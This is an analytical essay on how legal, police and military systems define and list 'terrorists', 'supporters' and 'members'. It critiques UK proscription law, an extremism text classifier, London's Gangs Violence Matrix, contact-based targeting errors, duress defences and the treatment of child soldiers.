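A speaker can be guilty without knowing that the organisation is banned. But the Brighton speaker says she didn't know that Hamas was mainly responsible for the attacks. If she didn't realise that people would take her to be referring to Hamas, she isn't guilty, even if everyone in the crowd understood her that way. Someone who did realise this could be guilty for making the same speech.

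The judges also decided that the offence is compatible with freedom of expression. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Proportionality by the back door* (2026), they invited trial judges to be "robust" in stopping weak cases.

A speaker's legal position can change even if his opinions don't. Britain banned only Hamas's military wing in 2001 and extended the ban to the whole organisation in 2021, after the government concluded that the distinction between the wings was artificial. From then on, a man who had praised Hamas's politicians but never its fighters could be committing a crime if he continued.

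### The dispute over the ban

The High Court ruled in February 2026 that the ban on Palestine Action was unlawful, partly because it restricted freedom of speech and assembly too much. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in June in *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). The judges gave the Home Secretary wide latitude on national security. They described the group as a covert network of cells whose actions were becoming more serious, and pointed to the risk to people as well as property.

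The Court of Appeal accepted that the ban on Palestine Action has a "chilling effect" on people who want to speak up for Palestinians but fear that police will think they support the group. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Ammori)* (2026) reports that the judges expected this to affect a significant number of people, some because they misunderstand the law. But they concluded that the core of free expression was untouched, since anyone can still support Palestine, criticise Israel or demonstrate against Elbit. Ammori appealed to the UK Supreme Court, which heard the case in November 2026. The court had not ruled by December 3, according to The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026).

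That day's verdicts show that prosecutors can secure convictions on conduct alone. A jury found eight activists guilty over a raid on an Elbit subsidiary in Kent in June 2024, a year before the ban. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Palestine Action*, two of them hadn't taken part in the break-in. One had helped prepare and stayed with others at a safe house, and the other had driven people away from the scene. Prosecutors used the ordinary offences of burglary and criminal damage, and had to show what each person had done.

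The Court of Appeal answered that prosecution usually comes after the damage, and that police may not discover a secret plan in time. Cutting off a group's money and recruits could prevent the next raid. This is a serious argument for acting against organisers and donors, but it is less convincing for someone who holds up a sign, because the link between her sign and a future raid is so indirect. The judges in *R v ABJ* made that link by reasoning that an organisation with many supporters is stronger and more determined, even if most of them do nothing else for it. That may be true of the supporters as a whole, but each one contributes very little, and the maximum sentence for expressing support is the same as for membership.

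The United States also designated Palestine Action in August 2026, but a New Yorker who held up the same sign on her own initiative would be within her rights. The table compares the two countries' rules once a foreign group is on both lists.

| Involvement | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privately agreeing with the group | Lawful | Lawful |
| Publicly supporting its aims | Lawful | Lawful |
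| Praising the group independently | Lawful, except for incitement to imminent crime | A crime if the speaker knowingly and unreasonably risks encouraging support for it |
| Sending it money | A crime | Usually a crime |
| Training its members in peaceful methods | A crime | A crime in some forms, such as arranging a meeting to further its activities |
| Joining but doing nothing | Lawful under the material support law | A crime |
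| Cooking for it under its orders | A crime | A crime if the cook belongs to it |

The developers of a system that used the label "supporter of a terrorist organisation" would therefore need to specify which country's law it applied, and as of what date. Circuit Magazine (2026) reports that 2,819 of 3,061 terrorism arrests in the year to March 2026 were linked to supporting Palestine Action. The average age in those cases was 59, compared with 31 in the others. If the developers used that year's arrests as examples of terrorists, they would train the system mainly on people in late middle age at demonstrations.

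### From a statement to a type of person

A jury in a case like the Brighton speaker's has to consider what one person knew and risked on one occasion. In *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025), Lane, Holmes and colleagues at QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, propose software that would assess people more broadly, by estimating their state of mind from what they write online. It would alert an analyst if someone seemed likely to become involved in extremism or terrorism.

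The researchers tested the idea on 839 quotations by 48 people, taken from Wikiquote. The speakers included terrorists, extremists, politicians who stood in for the general population, and Muslim campaigners against violence. The researchers added the campaigners so that the system wouldn't treat talk about Islam as a warning sign. Three raters, who didn't see the speakers' names, labelled 681 quotations as centrist, 130 as extremist and 28 as terrorist.

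The labels apply to quotations, but their definitions describe people. "Terrorist", for example, means a criminal with an ideological motive who is willing to kill or harm civilians. A rater can tell whether an anonymous quotation approves of killing civilians, but not whether its author is a criminal.

The software converts each quotation into 512 numbers that represent its meaning and learns to separate the categories. It recognised 97 per cent of the terrorist quotations when separating them from all the others, and 81 per cent of the extremist ones in a separate test without the terrorist quotations. These figures don't measure how many of its flags were correct. In the terrorism test it also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other 811 quotations, or about 41, so only about 27 of its 68 flags (40 per cent) were correct. When it used all three labels at once, it classified 43 per cent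 of the extremist quotations as terrorist.

The data also come from very few terrorists. The proportions in the study correspond to 39 centrists, four extremists and five terrorists, so nearly all the terrorist quotations must come from five people. Lane and colleagues split the quotations into training and test sets but do not mention keeping each speaker's quotations together. The system may therefore have been trained on some of Osama bin Laden's quotations and then recognised his favourite subjects in the test. In a simpler version based on word counts, the words most typical of terrorist quotations referred to the "twin towers" and other buildings that terrorists had attacked.

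The next step moves from quotations to their authors. The researchers treat each statement as a "noisy measurement" of a person's state of mind, and they assign everyone in the data to one of the three types. Of the terrorists' quotations, 53.2 per cent were extremist, compared with 40.9 per cent of the extremists' and 0.7 per cent of the centrists'. Since 10.4 per cent of the 48 people were terrorists, 8.3 per cent extremists and 81.3 per cent centrists, the chance that the author of a single extremist statement is a terrorist would be:

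(0.532 × 0.104) ÷ (0.532 × 0.104 + 0.409 × 0.083 + 0.007 × 0.813) ≈ 58 per cent

That figure is high because the sample contains more terrorists than extremists. If one person in 10,000 were a terrorist and one in 100 an extremist, the same calculation would give about 0.5 per cent. A system that used its sample's proportions would treat angry people as probable terrorists.

The conclusion about a person can also outlast the attitude it was based on. When Lane and colleagues applied their tracking method to bin Laden, one measure of his state of mind stayed high after he had made some terrorist statements, even though he made more of the milder ones during the same period. That seems sensible for bin Laden, but the Front's sympathiser might have written one furious post on the night an air strike killed his neighbours, and regretted it since. His calmer posts would do little to clear him,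 because 22 per cent of the terrorists' quotations were centrist too, so an attitude he held for one evening would be treated as a lasting trait.

The experiments tested whether software could reproduce the raters' labels, not whether statements predict violence. The study, copyrighted 2020–2021, uses a text encoder from 2018, so a current language model would probably label the quotations more accurately. Predicting violence would still require evidence about what the people quoted went on to do. Lane and colleagues intend the alerts as leads for analysts, as SKYNET's flags were.

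### Scores and categories

Scoring people by their degree of involvement might seem fairer than a yes-or-no category, but it can rank a sympathiser above an active member. Suppose an army's system gives 40 points to anyone who has joined the Front, 25 to anyone who regularly works for it and 2 for each post that praises it. A sympathiser who has written 35 such posts gets 70 points for them, while a member who regularly works for the Front but has posted nothing gets 65.

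| | Cook | Sympathiser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has joined the Front | 40 | 0 |
| Works for it regularly | 25 | 0 |
| Posts that praise it | 0 | 70 |
| Total | 65 | 70 |

The totals contain more information than the word "supporter" does. But once the army acts against everyone who scores above 60, the cook and the sympathiser are on the same list as a commander who scores 98. If the army raises the threshold to 68, the cook drops off the list, but the sympathiser, who has never met a member, stays on it. No threshold would include the cook and exclude the sympathiser, because the sympathiser's score is higher.

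The army could cap the points for praise at 20. With a threshold of 60, the sympathiser would then stay off the list however much he posted. But this amounts to a rule that praise alone never makes someone a target. It would be better to write that rule into the definition, where a lawyer or commander can see it, than to leave it hidden in the points.

A score can also be ambiguous about what it measures. A score of 70 might mean that someone is fairly deeply involved, or that there is a 70 per cent chance he is a member. The QinetiQ system estimates probabilities, and so did Lavender, according to its users. If the Front's membership roll lists the cook, the probability that he is a member may be 99 per cent, although he has never carried a weapon. A commander who has hidden his links to the group might get 50 per cent. An officer who read these figures as a measure of danger would attack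 the cook before the commander.

Keeping the measures separate avoids some of these problems. A social media company needs to know what the sympathiser posted, and may have its own categories for this, such as Meta's "glorification" and "support". A bank needs to know who paid the Front, and an army needs to know who fights for it. The cook's 25 points for work would then count towards a decision about material support but not towards an air strike, unless the army had openly decided to treat support staff as targets.

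Each of these decisions still needs a threshold. Criminal courts need one too, since a jury must either convict or acquit, but a judge can take degree into account when sentencing. For expressing support for a banned group, the English sentencing guidelines range from a community order to 13 years in prison. An army that bombs everyone who scores above 60, by contrast, treats a man with 61 points the same as a commander with 98.

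## Former members and relatives

The man who left the Front two years ago is still on its roll, and his old calls are probably still in the army's files. The sleeping fighter's brother never joined, but his phone records look like a fighter's. Neither man is a threat, but a system can list the former member because its data are out of date, and the brother because it misidentifies him.

### When membership ends

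A regular army records the date a soldier leaves. Armed groups seldom issue discharge papers, so the ICRC accepts a lasting return to civilian life as proof of leaving. A fighter doesn't have to announce that he has given up his combat role, or even to leave the group. If he permanently takes up political or administrative work for the Front, he regains his protection, although a rule that targets all members would still cover him.

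The ICRC's guidance sets no minimum period after which a fighter counts as having left. For the first few weeks, a fighter who has gone home for the harvest looks the same as one who has quit. The ICRC says the signs of leaving vary with the political, cultural and military setting. It relies on attackers to judge those signs in good faith and to apply the usual presumption of protection when in doubt.

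Schmitt and the US manual both expect a fighter to show clearly that he has stopped. Handing in a rifle, for example, would give the army something to check. But if the Front shoots deserters, fighters have good reason to leave quietly, and those who do would not meet this requirement. A man who takes his rifle to an army post may also be shot on the way. The requirement is fair only if the army offers a safe way to meet it, such as an amnesty office, and makes sure that whoever keeps the target list learns who has stopped.

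A former fighter who has regained protection from attack can still be prosecuted. Members of armed groups have no combatant privilege, so the ICRC accepts that a state may try him for treason, arson or murder, and even for his past membership if national law makes that a crime. An attack is meant to stop a threat, which ends when he stops fighting, whereas a trial concerns what he has already done.

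The same ambush can therefore justify arresting a fighter years after it has stopped justifying an air strike on him. A database that lists him only as "Front fighter" can't record this difference. Deleting the entry when he leaves would lose evidence the police may need, and keeping it would leave him open to attack. The army has to keep the record of the ambush separate from the list of current targets.

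### Time limits and exit rules

A rule based on conduct needs a time limit, because a person who has once taken part in an ambush will otherwise meet it for life. A rule based on membership of the Front needs to specify what counts as leaving and who must check for it, because former members stay listed as members until someone finds out that they have left and records it.

A computer can apply a time limit on its own if it has the date of the act. An exit rule is harder to automate because it needs new information, and the absence of information can have more than one explanation. A man who no longer calls anyone in the Front may have left it or may have bought a second phone. One solution is to let every entry lapse after a set period, for example 12 months, unless an analyst finds fresh evidence of membership. The people who keep the list would then have to do the work of finding that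 evidence. This rule would also drop some members who are avoiding attention, and how much that matters depends on what the army does to people on the list.

A model trained on old records has neither kind of limit unless someone adds one. Suppose analysts labelled 400 people as members in 2022, and 100 of them have since left and now work in town and mostly call their families. If engineers combine those labels with this year's phone data, a quarter of the "members" in the training data will be former members. The model may then learn to treat working in town and mostly calling family as signs of membership.

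Using phone data from 2022 as well would fix that mismatch, but the model could still give former members high scores. If one feature is the number of calls a person has ever made to known fighters, that number can't fall after the person leaves. The engineers would have to date every label and count only recent calls. They should also include people who have left as examples of non-members, because otherwise the model has no examples of leaving to learn from.

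### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

For about 12 years, London's police kept a list called the Gangs Violence Matrix, which had a weak rule for removing people. They set it up after the 2011 riots to identify gang members involved in violence and people at risk from it. According to the Metropolitan Police, officers needed reliable intelligence from more than one source that someone belonged to a gang before adding him. They defined a gang as a fairly durable, mostly street-based group of young people who see themselves as a group, are seen that way by others, and engage in crime and violence. The definition didn't require each member to have been violent.

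After listing people, police scored their conduct. They gave points for violence and weapons offences, and for intelligence about access to weapons or involvement in gang violence, then graded everyone red, amber or green. A low score moved someone down the list but did not take him off it, and membership had no time limit. Amnesty International's 2018 report *Trapped in the Matrix* found that 40 per cent of the people listed had a harm score of zero, meaning that police had no record linking them to violence in the previous two years.

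Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated the Metropolitan Police's gang database in 2018. It accepted that the police had a valid reason to keep the database but found that they used it unlawfully. SCL's *Met Police’s use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018) quotes the regulator's main findings, including that the police had set no period after which they would delete a gang member's data. In some boroughs, officers kept the details of people removed from the database on an informal list of "gang associates" on an officer's own drive. According to Local Government Lawyer, police also went on monitoring people they knew were no longer active in gangs.

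The matrix also didn't separate victims from offenders. Some officers presumed that anyone who had been the victim of more than one gang-related crime had gang links, and the scoring guidance counted such attacks as part of the victim's crime history. The list didn't show when someone was there mainly because he had been a victim. As the regulator said, the presumption may be right in some cases, but a reader of the list couldn't tell which.

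Errors spread because the police sent the full, unredacted list to other public bodies and to private ones. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s investigation into the Metropolitan Police Service’s Gangs Matrix* (2018) warned that people could lose access to services because they were on the list. The ICO ordered the police to separate victims from offenders, delete the informal lists and review whom they shared the data with. The BBC's *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix* reported that the police removed 374 people in response.

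A review for the Mayor of London, published a month after the regulator's findings, recommended that the police recheck everyone with a harm score of zero. Within a year the list had shrunk by 31 per cent to 2,676 people, and the Mayor said the changes had affected nearly 490 people in the green band. A later review, which used data up to December 2021, put the list at 1,933 people, about half its peak of 3,881 in August 2017.

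The police maintained that the list saved lives. Their evidence came from about 7,000 people who had been on it. Convictions, cautions and warnings in this group rose before people were added, fell sharply while they were listed, and continued to fall, but more slowly, after they were removed. But police tend to add people when their offending is at its worst, and many young offenders would offend less a few years later whether or not they were listed. Without a comparison with similar people who were never listed, the figures can't show how much of the fall the list caused.

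The evidence is better for people who were removed from the matrix. An analysis published by the Mayor of London in 2021 found that most of them had very low rates of offending and of being victims in both the year before removal and the year after. This suggests that keeping them on the matrix had achieved little. It doesn't show that everyone on it could safely have been removed, because the police had presumably chosen people who seemed harmless. Arditti and Bryant (2018) had argued in *The Matrix Reloaded* for improving the matrix instead of dismantling it, and for a time the police took that approach.

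A lawsuit by the musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group Unjust UK ended that effort. In November 2022, days before the hearing, the police removed more than 1,100 people and promised a complete redesign, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. They also conceded that the matrix had violated the right to private and family life. They had published no clear, enforceable policies for it until October 31, 2022, and could not show that the intrusion was proportionate. They did not accept that it was racially discriminatory, although about 79 per cent of the people on it were Black.

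The police stopped using the matrix on February 13, 2024 and planned to destroy its data a year later. Deletion takes everyone off the list, but it can also hurt people whom the police had listed by mistake. In *Escaping the Matrix*, Ffrench and Whitfield (2024) urged lawyers to request clients' records before the deadline, because someone who can't prove he was on the list can't find out who received his data or what they did with it. Some agencies had also built databases from the police data. The settlement required the police to tell these agencies whom they had removed, so that those people wouldn't remain in the agencies' databases.

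### A list whose scores expire

The Metropolitan Police now uses the Violence Harm Assessment, which scores people for violence, not gang membership. The force says points from crime reports fall by a third after every 12 months. In an invented example, a stabbing might earn 90 points and a lesser assault 45, with a threshold of 30 and each reduction applied to the points that remain.

| Time since the offence | Stabbing | Lesser assault |
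| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 year | 90 | 45 |
| 1 year | 60 | 30 |
| 2 years | 40 | 20 |
| 3 years | 27 | 13 |

If neither man offends again, the one who committed the assault drops below the threshold after two years and the one who committed the stabbing after three, because more serious acts count for longer. Nobody has to prove that he has changed. The score never quite reaches zero, so a person leaves the list when it falls below the threshold.

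People leave this list quickly. The Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026) counted 1,632 people on it on July 3, 2026. Over the previous four months, 770 people had joined and 710 had left. The number who left equals about 45 per cent of the 1,572 people listed in March. This turnover could mean that old offences are expiring as intended, or that many people have scores near the threshold and keep crossing it. Local officers can also ask for someone's removal, but by March 2024 they had done so only five times, and all five requests were granted.

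The new criterion hasn't removed the racial imbalance. Officers recorded 62 per cent of the people on the list in July 2026 as Black. That figure alone doesn't prove bias, since a fair test would compare the list with the people who commit such violence. The mayor's researchers made that kind of comparison for the old matrix in 2022 and found that young Black men were over-represented compared with their share of both recorded offending and victims.

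### Punishing the family

Ffrench and Whitfield cite Amnesty's report that, because of the matrix, a family received a letter threatening them with eviction unless their son ended his involvement with gangs. He had been dead for more than a year. An exit rule that covered death would have prevented the letter, but if he had been alive, his parents and siblings would still have faced eviction for something he did.

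In war, Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids punishing protected people for offences they did not personally commit. It also bans "collective penalties" and all measures of intimidation. The Convention protects civilians in the hands of an enemy or occupying power, so it doesn't apply to a landlord in London. A 1977 treaty contains a similar ban for civil wars.

The best-known dispute about this ban concerns Israel's demolition of the family homes of Palestinians who have carried out attacks. The army relies on an emergency regulation that Britain issued in 1945, when it ruled Palestine. The attacker is often dead or in prison by the time of the demolition, so his parents, wife, children or siblings lose their home.

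The Israeli government says it demolishes homes to deter attacks, not to punish anyone. A man who is willing to die may still care what happens to his mother. The government also says the regulation is part of local law, and it disputes that the Fourth Geneva Convention formally applies to the territories. Israel's Supreme Court has approved most demolitions that families have challenged, but it requires demolitions to be proportionate and has sometimes limited them to the part of the house where the attacker lived.

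Human rights groups, UN bodies and some of the court's own judges object that the family suffers for another person's act, whatever the army's purpose. Deterrence is also a poor defence under Article 33, because deterring people by threatening their families is a form of intimidation, which the article bans too. The convention also forbids an occupying power to destroy private property unless military operations make the destruction absolutely necessary.

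The evidence on whether demolishing attackers' homes deters attacks is mixed. An Israeli military committee doubted that the policy did more good than harm, and the army suspended it in 2005 but resumed it in 2014. The economists Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor found that, during the second Palestinian uprising, suicide attacks fell after the army demolished attackers' homes, though the effect soon faded. Demolitions based only on a house's location were followed by more attacks. If the first finding is right, the policy may have saved lives, and its defenders can reasonably ask critics to take that into account. But Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention makes no exception for collective penalties that deter attacks, so the critics have the better legal case.

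Demolishing an attacker's family home can take the home of a sister who knew nothing about the attack. Defenders of the practice say that relatives often know in advance. Some do, but a brother who hid the explosives can be tried for hiding them, under a rule about conduct and with evidence about him.

### How a brother comes to resemble a fighter

An army that doesn't want to punish families can still put relatives on a target list by mistake, because many systems look for people whose contacts overlap with a known member's. Suppose the sleeping fighter regularly calls seven relatives and five other members of the Front. His brother, who has his own phone, calls the same seven relatives, plus five workmates of his own. A comrade from another valley calls the same five members and seven relatives of his own. One common measure of similarity divides the number of contacts two people share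 by the number of different contacts they have between them. Compared with the fighter, the brother scores 7/17, or about 0.41, and the comrade scores 5/19, or about 0.26, so this measure ranks the brother as the closer match.

| Compared with the sleeping fighter | Shared contacts | Different contacts in total | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brother | 7 | 17 | 41 per cent |
| Comrade | 5 | 19 | 26 per cent |

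The brother has never spoken to anyone else in the Front, but by this measure he resembles the fighter more than the comrade does. Location data make the problem worse. Two brothers who sleep in the same house for eight hours a night are together for 240 hours in 30 days, while a comrade who meets the fighter twice a week for two hours at a time is with him for about 17.

Engineers could leave relatives out of the comparison. The brother's overlap would then fall to zero and the comrade's would rise to 100 per cent. But the system would need data on who is related to whom, and armies don't always have reliable family records. In a group that recruits through families, the change would also make the system miss some real members.

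If the brothers share one phone, leaving out relatives doesn't help, because the fighter's calls still count as his brother's. Someone has to establish who was using the phone for each call, for example by comparing voices or by matching the phone's location with a sighting of one of the men. Until then, the army shouldn't count the calls as evidence about either brother.

Kinship may still carry some information about who is a fighter. Suppose one in ten brothers of fighters is a fighter, compared with one in 100 other men. A man with a brother in the Front is then ten times as likely as other men to be a fighter, and a model will give the feature a lot of weight. But nine out of ten of these brothers are not fighters. The connection might be reason to look more closely at a man, but it is far from enough to justify attacking him.

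The mistake can also spread. Once the brother is listed as a member, his five workmates have regular contact with a "known member", so their scores rise too. If engineers use the list to train the next version, that version learns to identify members partly from the brother's data.

London police say that with their new tool they score each person separately and don't add family or friends just because they are associated with someone on the list. They acknowledge that action against a listed person may still affect his family, and say that officers should consider this effect and be able to justify it. The rule against adding people by association matters even more for a target list than for a police list, because an exit rule can't help the fighter's brother, who never joined the Front and can't stop being his brother.

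## Coerced members and child recruits

The sleeping fighter's brother gets onto a target list because the system makes a factual error. But a list with no factual errors can still include people who may not be to blame, such as the shopkeeper who pays the Front under threat and the 14-year-old boy it took from his village. The shopkeeper hands over money every month, so a conduct rule against paying the Front covers him. The boy is a trained member, so a membership rule covers him, and a conduct rule will too once he joins an ambush.

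To exclude coerced members and child recruits, a definition must also require responsibility, meaning that the person had a real choice and could understand what he was doing. Whether a definition needs this element depends on the purpose of the list. A court that punishes people for helping the Front needs it, because punishment expresses blame. A patrol under fire doesn't, because a kidnapped child who is shooting at it is as dangerous as a volunteer. It is less clear whether other decisions need it, such as refusing someone asylum or bombing a camp where recruits are asleep.

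### A kidnapped child who became a commander

In 1987 the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group from northern Uganda, abducted Dominic Ongwen, then about nine, on his way to school. The group trained him to fight. He was a major by 18 and later commanded one of its four brigades. The International Criminal Court (2021) tried him only for crimes from July 2002 to December 2005, which it said he had committed as a "fully responsible adult". It convicted him of 61 crimes, including murder, torture, sexual slavery and conscripting children under 15, as the LRA had conscripted him.

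Ongwen pleaded duress. Under the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, this defence has three conditions:

1. The person acts because of a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to himself or someone else.
2. He acts necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat.
3. He doesn't intend to cause more harm than he is trying to avoid.

His lawyers argued that the threat came from the violent world in which the LRA had raised him. According to The Elephant (2021), a Kenyan magazine, prosecutors answered that other abducted children had later escaped, although the LRA threatened to kill any it recaptured. The judges decided Ongwen didn't meet even the first condition. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that they found he had passed up chances to leave, disputed orders from the LRA's leader, Joseph Kony, and abused his "so-called wives" in private, when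 nobody was there to force him.

The International Criminal Court's appeal judges upheld the conviction in December 2022 and found no error in the rejection of duress, according to the court's press release *Ongwen case*. In their view, a threat must be real and present at the time of the crime, and merely believing there is a threat is not enough.

This evidence is convincing on whether anyone was forcing Ongwen to act in 2004, but less so on whether a man who grew up in the LRA from the age of nine is as blameworthy as one who joined at 25. At sentencing, the judges of the International Criminal Court thought his crimes grave enough for life imprisonment but gave him 25 years, partly because of his abduction and childhood. The court refused to reduce the sentence further for duress, calling the claim "entirely unconvincing".

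A database that marked Ongwen as a "coerced recruit" in 1987 would have been right. In 2004 the mark would still have been accurate as history, but it would no longer have shown whether he was acting under a threat. Someone can be coerced into joining and later act freely, or join freely and later be coerced, so anyone who adds coercion to a definition has to record when it happened and check for it again for each later act.

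### Killing innocent people under threat

Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in shooting Bosnian Muslim men from Srebrenica who had surrendered in July 1995. The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* records that he remembered killing about 70 people. He pleaded guilty but said he had no choice. According to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the trial, his lawyers claimed that he and his family would have suffered if he had refused.

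The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) found no established rule of international law on whether duress can excuse a soldier who kills innocent people. Its press release, *Erdemović Case* (1997), reports that the majority decided duress "does not afford a complete defence". The vote was three to two. IWPR noted that judges could still take the threat into account when sentencing the soldier.

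The majority reasoned that the laws of war exist to protect people, and that accepting the defence would weaken those laws. Antonio Cassese, who presided over the appeal and dissented, would have allowed the defence if four conditions were met: the threat was immediate and severe, the accused had no other way to escape it, the harm he did was not disproportionate to the harm he avoided, and he had not put himself in that position voluntarily. The third condition matters most in firing squad cases. If the other soldiers would have killed the prisoners anyway, a man killed for refusing would have added his own death without saving anyone.

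The duress defence failed for Erdemović and Ongwen for different reasons. Erdemović's judges held that even a genuine threat couldn't fully excuse killing innocent people, while Ongwen's judges found that he had faced no such threat. The Rome Statute, adopted after the Erdemović ruling, allows duress as a defence. Lubaale (2025) argues in *The Defence of Duress* that the International Criminal Court has still not settled whether duress can excuse killing innocent people.

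The court has also rejected a duress defence from a man who joined freely. Al Hassan, whom Lubaale describes as the de facto chief of the Islamic police in Timbuktu, joined the armed groups that occupied the city in 2012. He later argued that they would have harmed him or his family if he had disobeyed. In 2024 most of the judges held that he had known the groups' goals when he joined and couldn't rely on a danger to which he had willingly exposed himself. Judge Mindua dissented because he thought Al Hassan lived under a threat that could have been carried out at any time. Lubaale criticises Mindua for citing no concrete evidence of what would have happened if Al Hassan had left.

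But Lubaale also thinks the court is too strict in requiring that the threatened harm would follow "sufficiently soon". The usual reason for requiring this is that anyone with more time could go to the police. Suppose the Front tells a recruit that if he runs away, it will kill his mother the next time it passes through his village. The killing may be weeks away, but if there are no police in the valley, he can't use that time to get their help. Lubaale would rely instead on the second condition, whether the person acted reasonably given the options he had. That seems the better test, although it requires knowing much more about his situation.

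### Cooking for kidnappers

An American immigration rule about helping armed groups makes no exception for coercion. The applicant in the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of A-C-M-* (2018) was a Salvadoran woman whom guerrillas had kidnapped in 1990. They forced her to watch her husband, an army sergeant, dig his own grave before they killed him. Under threat of death, she cooked, cleaned and washed clothes for them. They also made her train with weapons.

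An immigration judge said she would have granted the woman asylum if the law didn't bar people who have given material support to a terrorist organisation. The board that hears appeals from immigration judges decided, by two votes to one, that the bar applied. It had ruled in 2016 that there was no exception for duress, and it now held that the amount of help doesn't matter either, as long as the help has a "logical and reasonably foreseeable tendency" to sustain the group. The majority reasoned that if the woman hadn't done the chores, someone else would have had to. She had already lost another way to stay in the country because she had been forced to take weapons training.

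The majority cited the lack of a duress exception as a reason not to exempt small amounts of help. It thought Congress was unlikely to have barred people who were forced to help while exempting those who willingly gave a little. But this reasoning uses the harshest part of the rule to justify making the rest harsher.

Linda Wendtland, the dissenting board member, wrote that the woman had done these chores "as a slave". She argued that the law's examples of material support, such as weapons, money and safe houses, are things a group can use to carry out attacks or easily convert to that use. She said that under the majority's reasoning, giving a thirsty member a glass of water or selling him groceries on the same terms as any other customer would count as material support. The majority replied that the government could exempt such cases.

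In 2018, the Department of Homeland Security could grant an exemption for help given under duress. It had also created exemptions for insignificant help to groups the government hadn't designated, for certain routine commercial transactions and humanitarian aid, and for help given under "substantial pressure" that fell short of duress. But it considered an exemption only after a final order to remove the person from the country, and only if the terrorism bar was the sole obstacle. The decision was discretionary, and courts couldn't review it.

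The Ninth Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court for the western United States, accepted that the bar applies even under duress but said it hadn't decided whether cooking counts as material support.

Ignoring blame makes sense only if the bar identifies people who pose a threat, and it doesn't. The law treats people who have engaged in terrorist activity, which it defines to include material support, as a danger to the country. But what the woman did as a captive in 1990 is almost no evidence of whether she was dangerous 28 years later. So it isn't enough for supporters to say that the bar can ignore blame because it isn't a punishment.

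A system that applied the bar to asylum files would reproduce the problem. It could correctly flag every account of cooking for guerrillas as material support. The captives would then depend on officials in another office to grant exemptions, possibly years later.

### Age limits on recruitment

Children are a separate case because it makes no legal difference whether they volunteered. Under the Rome Statute, it is a war crime to conscript or enlist children under 15, or to use them to take an active part in hostilities. This covers a commander who accepts a willing boy of 14 as well as one who kidnaps him.

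The Optional Protocol on the involvement of children in armed conflict, a UN treaty of 2000, raises most of the limits to 18. Governments may not conscript anyone younger and must do everything feasible to keep soldiers under 18 out of direct fighting, but they may accept volunteers from the age of 16, with safeguards. Armed groups such as the Front should not recruit anyone under 18 or use them in fighting under any circumstances.

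The International Criminal Court can't try anyone for a crime committed before the age of 18. This includes a recruit of 16, even though recruiting him isn't a war crime under the Rome Statute. National law can set a lower age of criminal responsibility.

These limits concern who may recruit a child or put him on trial, not whether an enemy may shoot him. Armies encounter child soldiers often enough to plan for it. The Canadian Armed Forces' *Integrating the Prevention of the Unlawful Recruitment and Use of Child Soldiers* (2024) cites a UN count of more than 6,310 children unlawfully recruited or used by armed forces and groups in 2021.

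### Whether soldiers may attack a child who fights

On the ordinary reading of the law of war, which the ICRC accepts, the rules on direct participation and combat roles apply to children and adults alike. The practical argument for this is strong, because a soldier can't check the age of someone aiming a rifle at them, and making children immune from attack would give armed groups a reason to recruit more of them and put them in front.

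Critics object that this turns a child's recruitment, a crime against him, into the reason an army may kill him. The ICRC answers the general complaint by saying that losing protection isn't a penalty, which is correct but doesn't remove the unfairness. Some lawyers therefore want soldiers to capture children or use less force where they can do so without serious risk. Others would let soldiers attack a child only while he is taking part in fighting, even if his role would make an adult a target at any time.

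Canada's military doctrine calls for some restraint toward child soldiers but does not grant them immunity. The Canadian Armed Forces (2017) issued the doctrine after talks with Roméo Dallaire, a retired general and senator who had faced child soldiers himself. Legion Magazine quotes its instruction that troops should "seek to de-escalate confrontations with child soldiers" wherever possible. But troops must be ready to use deadly force, for example to defend themselves or others. The Canadian Armed Forces' *Aide-Memoire* (2024) still lists the 2017 document as the doctrine on such encounters.

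McMahan's account of liability supports restraint, since a kidnapped boy of 14 bears little or no responsibility for the danger he poses. The case of the man falling from the cliff suggests that a soldier still doesn't have to let the boy kill him. But this argument for self-defense depends on an immediate danger, so it justifies shooting the boy during an ambush much more easily than bombing him in bed because he may join one next month.

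For that reason, the proposal to drop the round-the-clock rule for children seems right. Its drawback is that a 16-year-old fighter would regain protection from deliberate attack between ambushes. An army could still arrest him or attack adult fighters in the same camp. If the law treated him as a civilian there, his expected death would count against an attack on the camp.

### Estimating age from a face

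A rule about children needs a way to recognise them. Software that estimates age from photographs has improved a great deal, mostly for checking who may buy alcohol or use a website. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests this software, the best program in 2014 was wrong by 4.3 years on average. In a February 2026 test, the best average error for South Asian women was 2.5 years, as Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reported.

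An average error of 2.5 years is small when estimating the age of a 40-year-old man but large when deciding whether a boy is under 15. The table assumes that the software's estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with an average error of 2.5 years. It shows how often the software would misjudge a boy of exactly 14 and a man of exactly 20 if an army spared everyone estimated to be younger than the limit.

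| Limit the software applies | Boy of 14 looks old enough to attack | Man of 20 looks too young to attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 37 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 18 | 10 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 25 | under 0.1 per cent | 94 per cent |

NIST measures a version of the error in the last row. Shops that sell alcohol often ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove they are 18, and a false positive in NIST's test is a minor who passes as 25 or older. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports a lowest false positive rate of 1.7 per cent in May 2026, plus or minus 1 percentage point. That rate is for minors in general and may not match the rate for a boy of 14.

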